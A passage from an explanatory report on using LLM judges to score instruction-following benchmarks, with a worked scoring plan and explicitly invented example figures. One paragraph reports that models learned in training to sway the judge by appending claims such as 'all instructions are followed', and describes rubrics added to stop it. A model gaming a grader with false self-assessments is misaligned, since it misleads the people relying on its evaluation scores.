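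That figure is low for a judge whose verdicts are combined into a prompt-level score. AdvancedIF averages about 7.6 criteria per prompt, so a judge that wrongly rejected 3% of met criteria, with each error independent of the others, would fail about a fifth of perfect responses. GPT-5 scored highest in the original results, at 77.9%, so judge errors could in principle account for much of its shortfall.

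He et al. found that models also learned during training to sway the judge by ending responses with claims such as "all instructions are followed". They added two rubrics to every prompt, one requiring that the response contain no such self-assessment and the other that its last sentence be complete. They report that this stopped the behaviour, but they give only examples, not rates.

### A scoring plan for one instruction

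Suppose a company tests models on instructions like this one: "Write to a customer whose parcel is late. Tell her it will now arrive on 14 March, use at most 40 words, and sound apologetic without grovelling." The evidence above points to the following division of work:

| Requirement | Evaluator | Check |
|---|---|---|
| At most 40 words | program | count the words in the unedited response |
| New delivery date | LLM judge, told the date | does the message say that the parcel will arrive on 14 March? |
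| Tone | LLM judge, compared with human labels | does the message apologise clearly, and only once? |
| The request | LLM judge | could the company send this message as it stands? |

Searching for "14 March" is an unreliable way to check the date, because it would reject "it will reach you on March 14th" and accept "we cannot deliver by 14 March". The tone rubric defines "without grovelling" clearly enough for two readers to apply it in the same way, but whoever wrote the instruction should decide whether the limit is a single apology. The last rubric is meant to catch responses such as "Sorry. 14 March.", which meets the three constraints but is useless.

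A judge model that reasons can apply all three rubrics in one call. If the model doesn't reason, it is safer to use a separate call for each rubric and have the judge give its reasons before its verdict. If the company has money left over, the evidence favours spending it on human labels before repeated runs or a jury of several judge models.

Now suppose the company has 400 such instructions and people label a random 200 of one model's responses. With invented but plausible figures, the results for the three constraints might be:

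| Constraint | Accepted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 92% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 92% |
| Date | 88% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 89% |
| Tone | 85% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 82% |

The tone score should be reported with its margin of error, which is about 10 points either way after the correction. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of about 5 points either way, so for this one model the company should report the human result for tone. The judge becomes useful when there are many models or versions to compare, and even then each needs some human labels of its own.

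The company should calculate the prompt-level score from the same human-labelled responses, not by multiplying the rates in the table. It should also publish the rubrics, the rule for counting words, the judge's exact version and prompt, and whether the judge answered the rubrics together or separately. It should rescore the 400 responses with a judge from another company and publish both results, because three judges on CF-Bench still differed by 12 points under the best method Pan and colleagues tried.
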